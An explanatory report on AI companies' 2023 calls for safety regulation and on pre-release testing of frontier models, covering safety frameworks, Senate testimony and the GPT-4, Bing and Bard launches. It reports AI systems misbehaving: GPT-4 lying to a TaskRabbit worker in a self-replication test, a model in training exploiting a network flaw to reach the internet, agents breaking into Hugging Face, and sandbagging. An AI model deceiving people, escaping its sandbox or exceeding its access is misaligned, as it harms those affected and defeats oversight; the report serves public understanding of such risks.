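# AI companies' calls for safety regulation in 2023, and the conflict between releasing models fast and assessing their risks first

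## What does it mean to assess an AI model before release?

In a pre-release risk assessment, a developer uses tests and judgement to decide whether an AI model is safe enough to offer to users. There is no standard procedure, and each large developer has written its own, mainly for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In 2023, the companies that build these models told governments that the technology needed safety rules while competing to release new models as fast as they could. Whether a company can do both depends a good deal on what an assessment involves and how long it takes.

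Five American companies dominate the field: OpenAI, Anthropic (founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021), Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon also build models and have invested heavily in OpenAI and Anthropic. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are some months behind.

The commercial race among AI companies dates from 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on the web. OpenAI (2022) offered it free as a research preview, to collect feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses. Many OpenAI employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch, according to an account that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog. Those who noticed had a betting pool on the number of users in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and ChatGPT had a million within five days. Within four months, Microsoft had built an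 OpenAI model into its Bing search engine, Google had announced a rival called Bard, and Anthropic had released Claude.

### From training to release

An imaginary model can serve as an example. Its developer follows rules like those in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's safety framework, or written policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but the 2025 version still describes the steps of an assessment unusually fully.

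Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The developer first trains the model on a huge amount of text (pretraining) and later has it attempt tasks and rewards it for completing them (reinforcement learning). When training ends, the developer has a file containing the weights and knows how well the model did on its training tasks, but knows little about what else it can do.

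Some of the assessment now comes before training ends. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration. Delaying a run leaves costly computers idle or means moving them to other work, and it pushes back every later date.

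The model then goes into internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work, often long before the public can. They may give it access to the internet, their Slack messages, and the company's code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of OpenAI's current rules. Employees learn how the model behaves on long, messy jobs that no test imitates well. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before the model enters this stage and another before it leaves. If the company delays internal deployment, it goes without the work the model could do, which can include helping to develop the next model.

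Outsiders have seen little of what happens before a model's release. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that third parties have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, while the risks depend on how developers use and govern the models internally.

Capability evaluations test whether a model can do something dangerous. Developers can run them on early snapshots as well as on the finished model. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. In each area, a model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and the Critical threshold if it opens an unprecedented route to such harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions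 of dollars in damage, and addresses lesser harms through other policies. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a person with basic technical training meaningful help towards creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.

For these tests, the developer uses a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, with the strongest settings and best supporting software available, to find out what a determined attacker could extract. Automated tests come first, and each has a score, set in advance, that counts as a sign of danger. If the developer needs more evidence, it uses slower methods such as expert red teaming, laboratory studies and outside evaluation. Automated tests fit a fast release schedule, but a launch that depends on a laboratory study has to wait for the results.

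A high score shows that a model has a capability, but a low score does not show that the capability is absent, because other testers or methods might find it. OpenAI therefore treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. A model may also perform worse in tests than in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. The framework's remedy is either a better test or a cautious upper estimate.

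Red teaming is less structured. People or programs try to make the model cause harm in order to find its weaknesses, which gives the developer a set of specific failures to fix. This can take a long time. More than 100 outside testers had access to snapshots of GPT-4o for several months before its release in 2024, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Much of that time can overlap with development, so red teaming need not delay a release by as long as the testing takes.

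The developer then builds safeguards against the dangers it has found. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor use and ban abusers, or give access only to people it has reason to trust. To prevent harm that the model might cause without a malicious user, the developer can restrict the model's permissions or require human approval for its actions. Under OpenAI's framework, staff write a report that lists each plausible route to severe harm, the safeguard against it, the evidence that the safeguard works and the remaining risk. Safeguards can also require more computing power, and Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

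OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI attaches no number to the phrase. A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the document not much of a commitment because its sections on safeguards specify no level of assurance. That criticism seems fair, since two people could read the same report, disagree about whether to release the model, and both be following the policy.

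The release decision therefore depends heavily on who makes it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they name, then makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may decide without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. At Amazon, senior leaders likewise review the safeguards as part of the release decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Amazon at 10% on whether it designates people to advise and challenge management on risk.

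These policies contain a release gate, a rule that forbids releasing a model until it meets stated conditions. But the person who judges whether it meets them runs the company that wants to sell it. Delay is also most expensive at this point, because the company has already paid for a product that earns nothing from customers until release. WPXI reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called even a six-week delay in training "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

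*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the release decision as a choice of whether, how and under what conditions to make a system available. In a staged release, the developer gives access to a few users first and widens it as evidence comes in, which lowers early sales. Under iterative deployment, OpenAI's policy since its early products, the company instead releases successive models to the public to learn from their use. OpenAI took this approach with ChatGPT, and the million people who joined in the first five days were in effect helping to test it.

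### Why a release is hard to undo

Most frontier models run on computers that the developer controls, and users reach them over the internet, so the developer can switch a model off. In June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had been offline for a week, *AI 173 AI Pauses* described a dispute over its return. The Trump administration wanted Anthropic to block a way around the model's refusals before bringing it back. The commentary argued that this was impossible, because the skill that lets a model repair insecure code also lets a user find out how to attack that code.

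A company can withdraw a released model, but doing so cuts off every customer who has built a product on it and does nothing about code already written or attacks already under way. Withdrawal also comes too late for the worst cases, where the harm is immediate or can't be remedied. Harm of this kind is one of the criteria OpenAI uses to select the dangers it tracks.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, run the model on a private machine and train it further. Of the safeguards described above, monitoring and selective access stop working, because the developer cannot see what people do with their copies, ban them or shut the copies down. Refusals last only until someone trains them away. Deleting the original leaves every copy in place. Testers therefore need to examine what the model could do after an attacker trains it further, and OpenAI's framework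 provides for this when the company plans to release weights. The framework also lists the release of weights as a change that can make an earlier assessment of the same model out of date. Theft has the same effect as publication, so frontier developers spend money on guarding weights that they never intend to publish.

### Pausing training, delaying release and limiting internal use

News reports often use "pause" for three different measures. Pausing training delays the creation of a more capable model, though the company can keep selling its existing models. Delaying release keeps an existing model from the public, but employees may continue to use it, even to build its successor. Limiting internal deployment restricts employees' use of the model.

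OpenAI took the first two measures in September 2026. On 20 September a model in training exploited a faulty network setting and gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. Separately, it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against unauthorized behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). On 30 November Anthropic announced all three measures. It moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, paused the general release of new advanced models, and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for research on future ones (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

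Delaying a release protects the public from misuse by customers, but it does much less to protect against accidents inside the company. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today's *Stop training new models*, citing reporting by the news site Axios, links that attack to unreleased models. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe.

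### The kinds of regulation

People who call for AI regulation may want very different things. The most far-reaching option is licensing, which requires a company to get official permission before it builds or releases certain models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how release permits might be introduced in stages. Companies would first share their own test results, independent bodies would later run the tests, and eventually a regulator could decide whether to authorize release. If the regulator had doubts, it could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training of the model.

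A law that only requires testing, perhaps by a government agency, restricts a company less than one that also includes a release gate, which blocks the launch if the result is bad. WPXI reported that in November 2026 Amodei asked for both mandatory tests and a block on training or deploying models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

Transparency laws require a company to publish its safety policy or test results, but the company still decides whether to release the model. The main American examples are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Supporters see such laws as a first step that gives lawmakers the evidence for binding rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that, if powerful AI is a year or two away, governments may not have time to pass those rules.

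Under liability law, a company may release what it likes but must pay if a court later holds it responsible for harm, so the law affects the release decision only through the prospect of paying. California's suit against OpenAI in November 2026 is a related case, brought by a state rather than an injured person. The attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

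The safety frameworks began as voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law enforces. Many contain serious promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists among their shared features a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready. Voluntary promises and legal duties have since become harder to tell apart. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices meet Californian and European requirements. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its own policies, some of which go beyond the law and all of which it can change when it chooses.

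### Who pays for waiting

Assessing a model takes time, and the delay hurts the company commercially. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases, and Amodei has called Anthropic's delays costly. The company that waits bears most of the loss itself, through lost sales and a shorter lead over competitors. Waiting lowers the chance of harm, but much of that harm would have fallen on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders.

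Further testing can be worth its cost to society but not to the company. Suppose, using invented figures, that another month of testing costs the company $500 million and removes a 1% chance of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage. The testing would prevent $1 billion of expected damage, so it would be worth the cost to society, leaving aside what users lose by waiting. But if the company would bear only $10 billion of the damage, through lawsuits and lost business, its own expected saving is $100 million, a fifth of the cost of testing. Managers who care about strangers may wait anyway, but they would have no financial reason to.

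Competition makes it harder to delay a release for assessment, because a rival may release a similarly dangerous model in the meantime. OpenAI has written a clause for this situation. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

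## What did AI companies ask governments for in 2023?

A law that bound every developer would make it easier for a careful company to delay a release while it assessed the risks, because the company would know that its rivals had to wait too. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic and the president of Microsoft all asked the US Senate for regulation. Their proposals differed in how much power a regulator would have and in whether that power would cover chatbots already in use.

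### OpenAI's licensing agency

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified on 16 May 2023 before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal. Senators from both parties said Congress had handled social media badly and should not repeat the mistake with AI. Senator Richard Durbin said he could not recall large corporations ever coming before the committee to "plead with us to regulate them".

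When John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). The agency would enforce safety standards, including specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as one for whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers. Altman also wanted audits by experts who worked for neither the company nor the agency.

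His prepared statement was softer. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a crucial threshold of capabilities, with incentives to comply. This wording allowed for registration alone, from which the government would learn only that a model exists. In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to senators on 22 June, Altman (2023) supported registration, disclosure and licensing together. He suggested that licence holders could be required to assess a model's risks before release and adopt state-of-the-art safeguards.

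Any such law has to specify which models need a licence. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked for a definition, Altman said the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing power used in training, though the figure would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do. When pressed for examples, he gave the ability to manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs and to help create new biological agents. Smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects (those that publish their models for others to use) would stay below the threshold and face lighter rules. GeekWire's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023) likewise reported that he wanted oversight to concentrate on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

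A capability threshold is probably a better measure of danger than a computing threshold, but it is awkward as a trigger for a licence. Before training a model, a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use, but it can find out what the model can do only by testing it afterwards. Altman wanted to license development as well as release, so some developers would learn that they had needed a licence only after building the model. A workable law would need either a forecast of capabilities or a computing threshold as a first filter.

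The law firm Pillsbury counted Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the senators at the hearing who supported the idea of an agency. But Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping new rules.

### An inspectorate for superintelligence

Six days after the hearing, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's proposal *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). It defined superintelligence as AI dramatically more capable than even artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that can match people across most kinds of work. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

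The founders modeled their proposal on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. An equivalent body for AI would cover any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a system. Tracking computing power and energy use would help inspectors find the projects. The founders suggested that companies first adopt parts of the regime voluntarily and that individual countries then put it into law.

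The founders also wanted the leading developers to coordinate. Governments could set up a joint project that absorbed many of the existing efforts, or developers could agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grew each year. Such a limit is an early form of pacing, which means slowing capability gains, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. It goes further than licensing, because a licensing agency might approve every model that passed its tests, however quickly new models arrived. The founders did not propose a figure for the limit or a start date.

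### Microsoft's licences and safety brakes

Microsoft published its own plan, *Governing AI* (2023), on 25 May, with a foreword by its president, Brad Smith. According to a summary by the trade site OnMSFT, the plan's five points called on governments to build on existing safety frameworks, require safety brakes, write laws that fit the way AI systems are put together, promote transparency and access, and work with companies on the social effects of AI. Microsoft proposed a new agency to license highly capable models and the infrastructure they run on.

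Smith gave more detail when he testified on 12 September. By then Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, had proposed a framework that included licensing by an independent oversight body. In *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, Smith (2023) called the framework "a strong and positive step" and proposed separate rules for each of three layers of the industry.

For the top layer, applications such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing Chat, Smith mainly wanted regulators to enforce existing laws. He pointed out that a bank may not discriminate against a mortgage applicant by race, whether or not it uses AI to make the decision. The next layer down is the models themselves. Smith thought that most of them needed no new legislation, but that developers of highly capable frontier models should need a licence. They might have to give notice of large training runs, look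 for dangerous capabilities, and have both their own staff and outside experts test a model extensively before release. The government might also control how a company deployed a model, and monitoring could continue after release.

The bottom layer is the data centres where developers train and run the models. Smith wanted to license their operators too, which would have put part of Microsoft's own business under the regulator. Operators would have to meet security standards and, at least for sensitive uses, know who their customers were, as banks must to catch money launderers. Developers of highly capable models would have to use licensed data centres, so the government could also intervene there if a developer ignored the rules.

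The safety brakes were for AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as electrical grids, water systems and traffic networks. Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) explained that they would let people quickly take back control. Smith compared them to the brake that catches a lift when its cable fails. Regulators would decide which systems needed a brake, developers would build it in, and operators would have to test it regularly and prove it worked. Smith admitted that few AI systems yet controlled such infrastructure, but he thought the rules should be ready before they did.

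### Anthropic's compulsory tests

Dario Amodei of Anthropic testified on 25 July, a few weeks after his company released its Claude 2 model in the United States. He was the most specific of the three about the danger. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) describes a six-month study in which Anthropic and biosecurity experts examined whether AI could help someone cause large-scale harm with biology. Some of the steps require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks. The models of the time could supply some of it, "incompletely and unreliably". If progress continued at that rate, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would supply all of it within two or three years, unless developers put safeguards in place. He gave few details, for understandable reasons, so outsiders could not check much of this from his testimony.

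Amodei asked Congress to require AI developers to prove their products safe before selling them, as carmakers and aircraft manufacturers must. New models would have to pass rigorous tests at checkpoints during training and again before release. The most urgent tests would check whether a model could help with biological, cyber or radiological attacks. Others could cover bias, misinformation, privacy, child safety, copyright and the risk of a system escaping human control. Days earlier, seven companies including Anthropic had promised the White House to do some of this voluntarily. Amodei wanted a law that made the tests compulsory for all models and kept any model that failed off the market.

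He also said that, because AI systems are hard to control, strict standards could bring "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and he accepted that this might be necessary. Ideally, he added, companies would compete to be the first to be able to release the next generation of systems safely. The rest of his programme was meant to make a slowdown feasible. The United States would guard its chips, chipmaking equipment and trained models against theft or uncontrolled release, to keep enough of a lead to impose strict rules on its own companies.

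Amodei proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that specializes in measurement, oversee the tests. NIST's expertise makes it a sensible choice for designing them. But it writes standards and does not police companies, so Congress would have had to give it or another agency the power to block a release.

Amodei told the senators that the science of testing AI was in its infancy, and that it was hard to learn everything a model might do wrong without releasing it widely. Smith similarly said that the full capabilities of frontier models might emerge only in practice, for instance through controlled releases. Both men were therefore asking governments to make a model's release depend on tests they did not fully trust themselves. This is a good reason to fund better tests, as Amodei proposed, and to release models in stages. It also means that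 a licence based on the tests of 2023 would have given less assurance than the comparison with aircraft suggests.

### Google and the joint statement

Google was less definite. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, announced its policy paper on 19 May in *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress* (2023). The paper's three goals were opportunity, responsibility and security. Governments should advance all three, and none at the expense of the others, according to Business Standard's *Getting AI right requires policy framework ensuring accountability* (2023). That position does not settle whether a company should need permission to release a model.

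In 2023, Amodei told the Senate that he had signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, along with the chief executives of other major AI companies and prominent academics, including his fellow witnesses Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. The statement proposed no rules. Amodei thought such long-term risks were at least potentially real, but too abstract to make good policy about directly. He preferred to start with nearer dangers, as practice for handling the long-term ones.

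In September, the Senate also heard from industry leaders at a closed-door AI Insight Forum. The public testimonies better show what each company was willing to request on the record.

### The industry's dissenters

IBM disagreed with Altman at the same hearing. Christina Montgomery, its chief privacy and trust officer, called for "precision regulation", which would govern particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The riskiest uses would face the strictest rules. Companies would have to assess the effects of those uses, test for bias, and disclose what data they had trained a system on and how well it worked. People would have a right to know when they were interacting with AI.

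Graham asked Montgomery whether the country needed an agency to regulate AI, and she said she did not think so. She said only that some tools would "potentially" need a licence. She argued that existing regulators already had authority in their own fields and that waiting for a new body could delay action on current harms. Senator Chris Coons objected that those regulators lacked money and many of the legal powers they would need.

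IBM's approach works well for a bank that uses AI to judge loan applications, because regulators can identify the use and hold the bank responsible for it. It works less well for the dangers that worried Amodei. Someone trying to make a pathogen will not file an impact assessment, and the developer may be the only one able to refuse to help. Senator Mazie Hirono raised the related problem that the same tool can write a joke or produce material for election fraud. A general-purpose model has no single use for the law to classify, so rules on uses would have to be combined with some rules on models.

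Others in the industry wanted less regulation than IBM did. Microsoft's own chief economist thought governments should wait for meaningful harm before regulating. Lawmakers would then know what they were trying to prevent, but waiting does not suit harms that are very large or irreversible. Smith took the opposite position when he asked for safety brakes on systems that barely existed yet.

Meta and some venture investors feared that licensing would harm start-ups and models with published weights. Altman's threshold would have protected most start-ups, at least until they grew. It would have protected Meta less, because a company would need a licence to publish a model above the threshold and might not get one, since it could not monitor the copies. Amodei listed the "uncontrolled release" of trained systems among the ways they could reach bad actors. Smith acknowledged that the effect on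 open-source models needed careful thought, but he did not propose a solution. The dissenters had identified a real drawback of licensing, and the companies asking for licences had not worked out how to address it.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who it covers | Does it cover products already on sale? | What must happen before release | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, to the Senate (Altman) | Developers of models above a capability threshold | Not by licence; existing laws apply | Safety tests and independent audits | A new US agency that can withdraw licences |
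| OpenAI, on superintelligence (OpenAI) | Any project above a capability or computing threshold | No | Inspections, audits and safety tests, with possible limits on deployment | An international body like the IAEA |
| Microsoft (Smith) | Frontier developers, AI data centres and AI that runs critical infrastructure | Existing laws for applications; unclear for the models behind them | Risk assessment and testing by staff and outsiders | An independent licensing body, with existing regulators for applications |
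| Anthropic (Amodei) | Developers of new models | No retesting proposed | Passing tests during training and before release | NIST, with help from other agencies |
| IBM (Hendrix) | Companies that build or use AI for high-risk purposes | Yes, if the use is high-risk | Impact assessments and disclosure | Existing regulators |

### Did the companies exempt their current products?

Critics charged that the companies wanted rules for future models but not for the ones they were selling. OpenAI's statements support much of this. Altman told Hirono that he wanted licensing for the approach to AGI, which he said might take a long time, and not for what models could do at the time. In their post on superintelligence, OpenAI's founders explicitly put current systems out of scope. They wrote that the risks of those systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies, and that society's likely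 ways of handling them seemed appropriate.

By June, Altman was proposing a threshold closer to existing models. He supported licences for "future generations" of the most capable models, those likely to be more capable than models "previously shown to be safe". This could have covered the successor to GPT-4, but it would have exempted GPT-4 itself, assuming someone had shown it to be safe. OpenAI had consulted outside experts about GPT-4 but had made its own decision to release the model in March. Quartz noted that it was also unclear which models would fall below OpenAI's threshold and escape regulation.

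The timing also suited OpenAI. Altman told the May hearing, under oath, that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and did not plan to start within six months, according to *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. If so, a licence that applied only from GPT-5 onwards would not have interrupted any of OpenAI's training at the time.

But OpenAI did accept some rules for products already in use. Altman agreed that people should know when they are talking to an AI, that companies should label generated images, and that users should be able to keep their data out of training. He liked Blumenthal's idea of independent scorecards for a model's accuracy. He also wanted a new liability framework that would divide responsibility for harm among AI companies, the businesses that build on their models, and users. He warned that if it were too strict, companies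 would restrict what their products could do. One of the licensing thresholds he improvised for Ossoff, the ability to influence a person's beliefs, might have covered models already on the market. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who testified beside him, had just cited early research in which chatbots changed users' views.

The charge fits the other companies less well. Smith named ChatGPT and Bing Chat as applications to regulate mainly through existing law, but he did not say whether the models behind them would need a licence. Amodei's tests would have applied to every new model, including Anthropic's next release, and could have covered the everyday harms of chatbots as well as catastrophes. He did not ask for Claude 2 to be tested retroactively. His biology study also found "the first, nascent signs of risk" in models that already existed, which is hard to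 reconcile with OpenAI's reassurance about current systems. IBM's rules would have applied to any product put to a high-risk use, however old it was.

Marcus wanted a tougher rule: a safety review before any wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration requires for new medicines. He said "somebody has to have their eyeballs on" a product for a hundred million people. Because the rule depended on the number of users, it would have covered a popular chatbot even if its model was weak. He also wanted an agency to monitor products after release, with the power to recall them.

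None of the three companies that asked for licences or compulsory tests proposed a new safety review for the general-purpose chatbots they already sold. For those products they relied on existing law, labels, disclosure and liability, most of which would leave a chatbot on the market while regulators or courts decided whether it had done harm. The charge is too broad if it means that the companies wanted no rules for current products, but it is accurate for the strongest rules they requested, which could have stopped a release.

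## How have models been tested before release since 2022?

When Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-4 for two months. No agency had checked the model before its release. OpenAI had decided for itself what to test, how long to spend on it and whether the results were good enough. Microsoft, Google and Snap had done the same for the chatbots they launched early that year.

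### GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document published with the model, states that OpenAI had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements. The company had begun some safety tests earlier, on versions saved during training.

More than 50 outside experts took part, from fields including chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI admitted that they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its way of finding them probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. The experts tried out early versions of the model, including one with few safeguards, and OpenAI used their findings to decide what to fix. Its own staff also ran automated tests that measured how often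 the model complied with prompts designed to draw out hate speech, advice on self-harm or help with crime. Testers attacked the launch version on 10 March, four days before the release, though they had already tested several similar versions.

To test whether GPT-4 could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, the experts put the same questions to it and to search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours with no loss of accuracy. But many of its answers, especially the longer ones, were too vague or inaccurate to use, and the testers could not get it to design a new biochemical substance. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough to produce a weapon. In cybersecurity, the model could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was bad at building attacks that exploited them. It wrote realistic phishing messages when given background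 on the target.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. Altman later gave the Senate this danger as an example of what a licence should test for. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to find out whether such a program, with a cloud computer and a little money, could earn more money and set up further copies. GPT-4 was ineffective at this, but in one of the smaller tasks it got a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out of websites, by claiming to have a vision impairment.

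ARC never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was in some cases better at solving problems. It also could not train the model further for the task, as a determined attacker might. On the day it launched the model, OpenAI published a statement that ARC would need to test the final version and be able to train it further before anyone could reliably judge the model's abilities in this area.

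The safeguards made GPT-4 82% less likely to respond to requests for forbidden content than GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model. On a standard set of prompts, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI still called the safeguards limited and in some cases brittle, and it had tested them mostly in English.

OpenAI also assessed what it called acceleration risk, the risk that releasing GPT-4 would intensify the race between developers, and so lower safety standards and speed up the arrival of powerful AI. The company gave this as one reason for the six months of safety work. It asked forecasters with good records in competitions how the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the launch would affect the race. They predicted that either a further six-month delay or a quieter launch would reduce acceleration.

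OpenAI did not wait the extra six months. It called its forecasting methods experimental and did not say how large a reduction the forecasters expected, so their answer is not enough to judge whether the delay would have been worthwhile. Still, two months before Altman described the risks of AI to the Senate, OpenAI had considered a longer wait and had been told that it would help.

Outsiders could check little of this work. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omitted the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing the "competitive landscape" and safety. The company promised to share more with some third parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against openness.

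The technical report is also relevant to a problem with Altman's licensing plan, that a developer learns what a model can do only after building it. OpenAI had accurately forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It had also forecast GPT-4's success rate on a set of coding problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth. If such forecasts worked for dangerous capabilities, assessment could start before training. OpenAI found that it could not yet forecast every capability. Larger models had been doing worse on one test, but GPT-4 unexpectedly did better.

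### Microsoft's Bing

Some members of the public were using GPT-4 before OpenAI had finished testing it. Microsoft opened a preview of Bing with a built-in chatbot on 7 February 2023. In March, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks, Fortune (2023) reported. People admitted from the waiting list were therefore using the model before OpenAI published its system card and before the last round of adversarial testing on 10 March.

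Microsoft (2023) said its staff worked with GPT-4 for months before the public release, but faults appeared within days. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, described a demonstration full of errors and a chatbot that wrote "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". Fortune (2023) reported that other users found the chatbot struggled with basic questions about the current year, used the past tense for future events and got financial calculations wrong.

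*The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft's post about the chatbot's first week, attributed its odd behaviour partly to long conversations. In sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that did not fit its intended tone. Many people were also using it for entertainment, which Microsoft had not fully expected. The company soon limited users to five questions per session (Tech Wire Asia, *Why is Microsoft limiting Bing chatbot to only five questions per session*). Microsoft could have set this simple limit from the start if it had tested longer conversations or listened to the people who had already had them.

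Semafor found that users had complained about the chatbot on a Microsoft forum during a test in India the year before. One said it had called her "irrelevant and doomed", and another wrote that it should be removed or fixed completely. A customer service representative replied but seemed not to know what the posts were about. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, at first said there had been no negative feedback of this kind, but later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. Apparently nobody who could act on the complaints had read them.

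Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models. In April 2026 the New Yorker reported that Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 there in 2022 without clearance from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. OpenAI had advised against the test, according to a summary of the article by the Indian news outlet Madhyamam. Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed it after the article came out.

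Microsoft describes the board as a process dating from 2021 for reviewing powerful models before their first release or their use in other products, and lists GPT-4 among the models it reviewed. The board may have reviewed GPT-4 even if the Indian test went ahead without approval, since the review could have happened later. OpenAI's directors seem to have had trouble finding out what the board had approved. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told them in late 2022 that the board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but the director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* relays a similar allegation from the New Yorker. Both versions rely on insiders, some of whom had fallen out with Altman.

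### Google's Bard

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented Bing. A sample answer in Bard's publicity wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. When the mistake became widely known on 8 February, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value.

In April 2023, Bloomberg reported that Google employees who tried Bard before its public release in March had warned that it gave false information and dangerous advice. It also reported that a manager had overruled a risk evaluation that found the product was not ready. The report relied partly on unnamed employees. Google presented Bard as an experiment.

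Alphabet's shares probably fell because investors worried that Google was falling behind, not because they objected to careless testing. The error in the advertisement was trivial compared with what the employees described, and the shares fell in the same week that Microsoft demonstrated a rival product. If investors were worried about competition, the fall gave Google a reason to release Bard sooner.

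### Snapchat's My AI

British data protection law already required companies to write a risk assessment before they used personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. My AI, a Snap chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology, was a test of how well that duty worked in practice. Snap first considered the idea in January 2023 and launched the chatbot on 27 February for subscribers to its paid service, Snapchat+.

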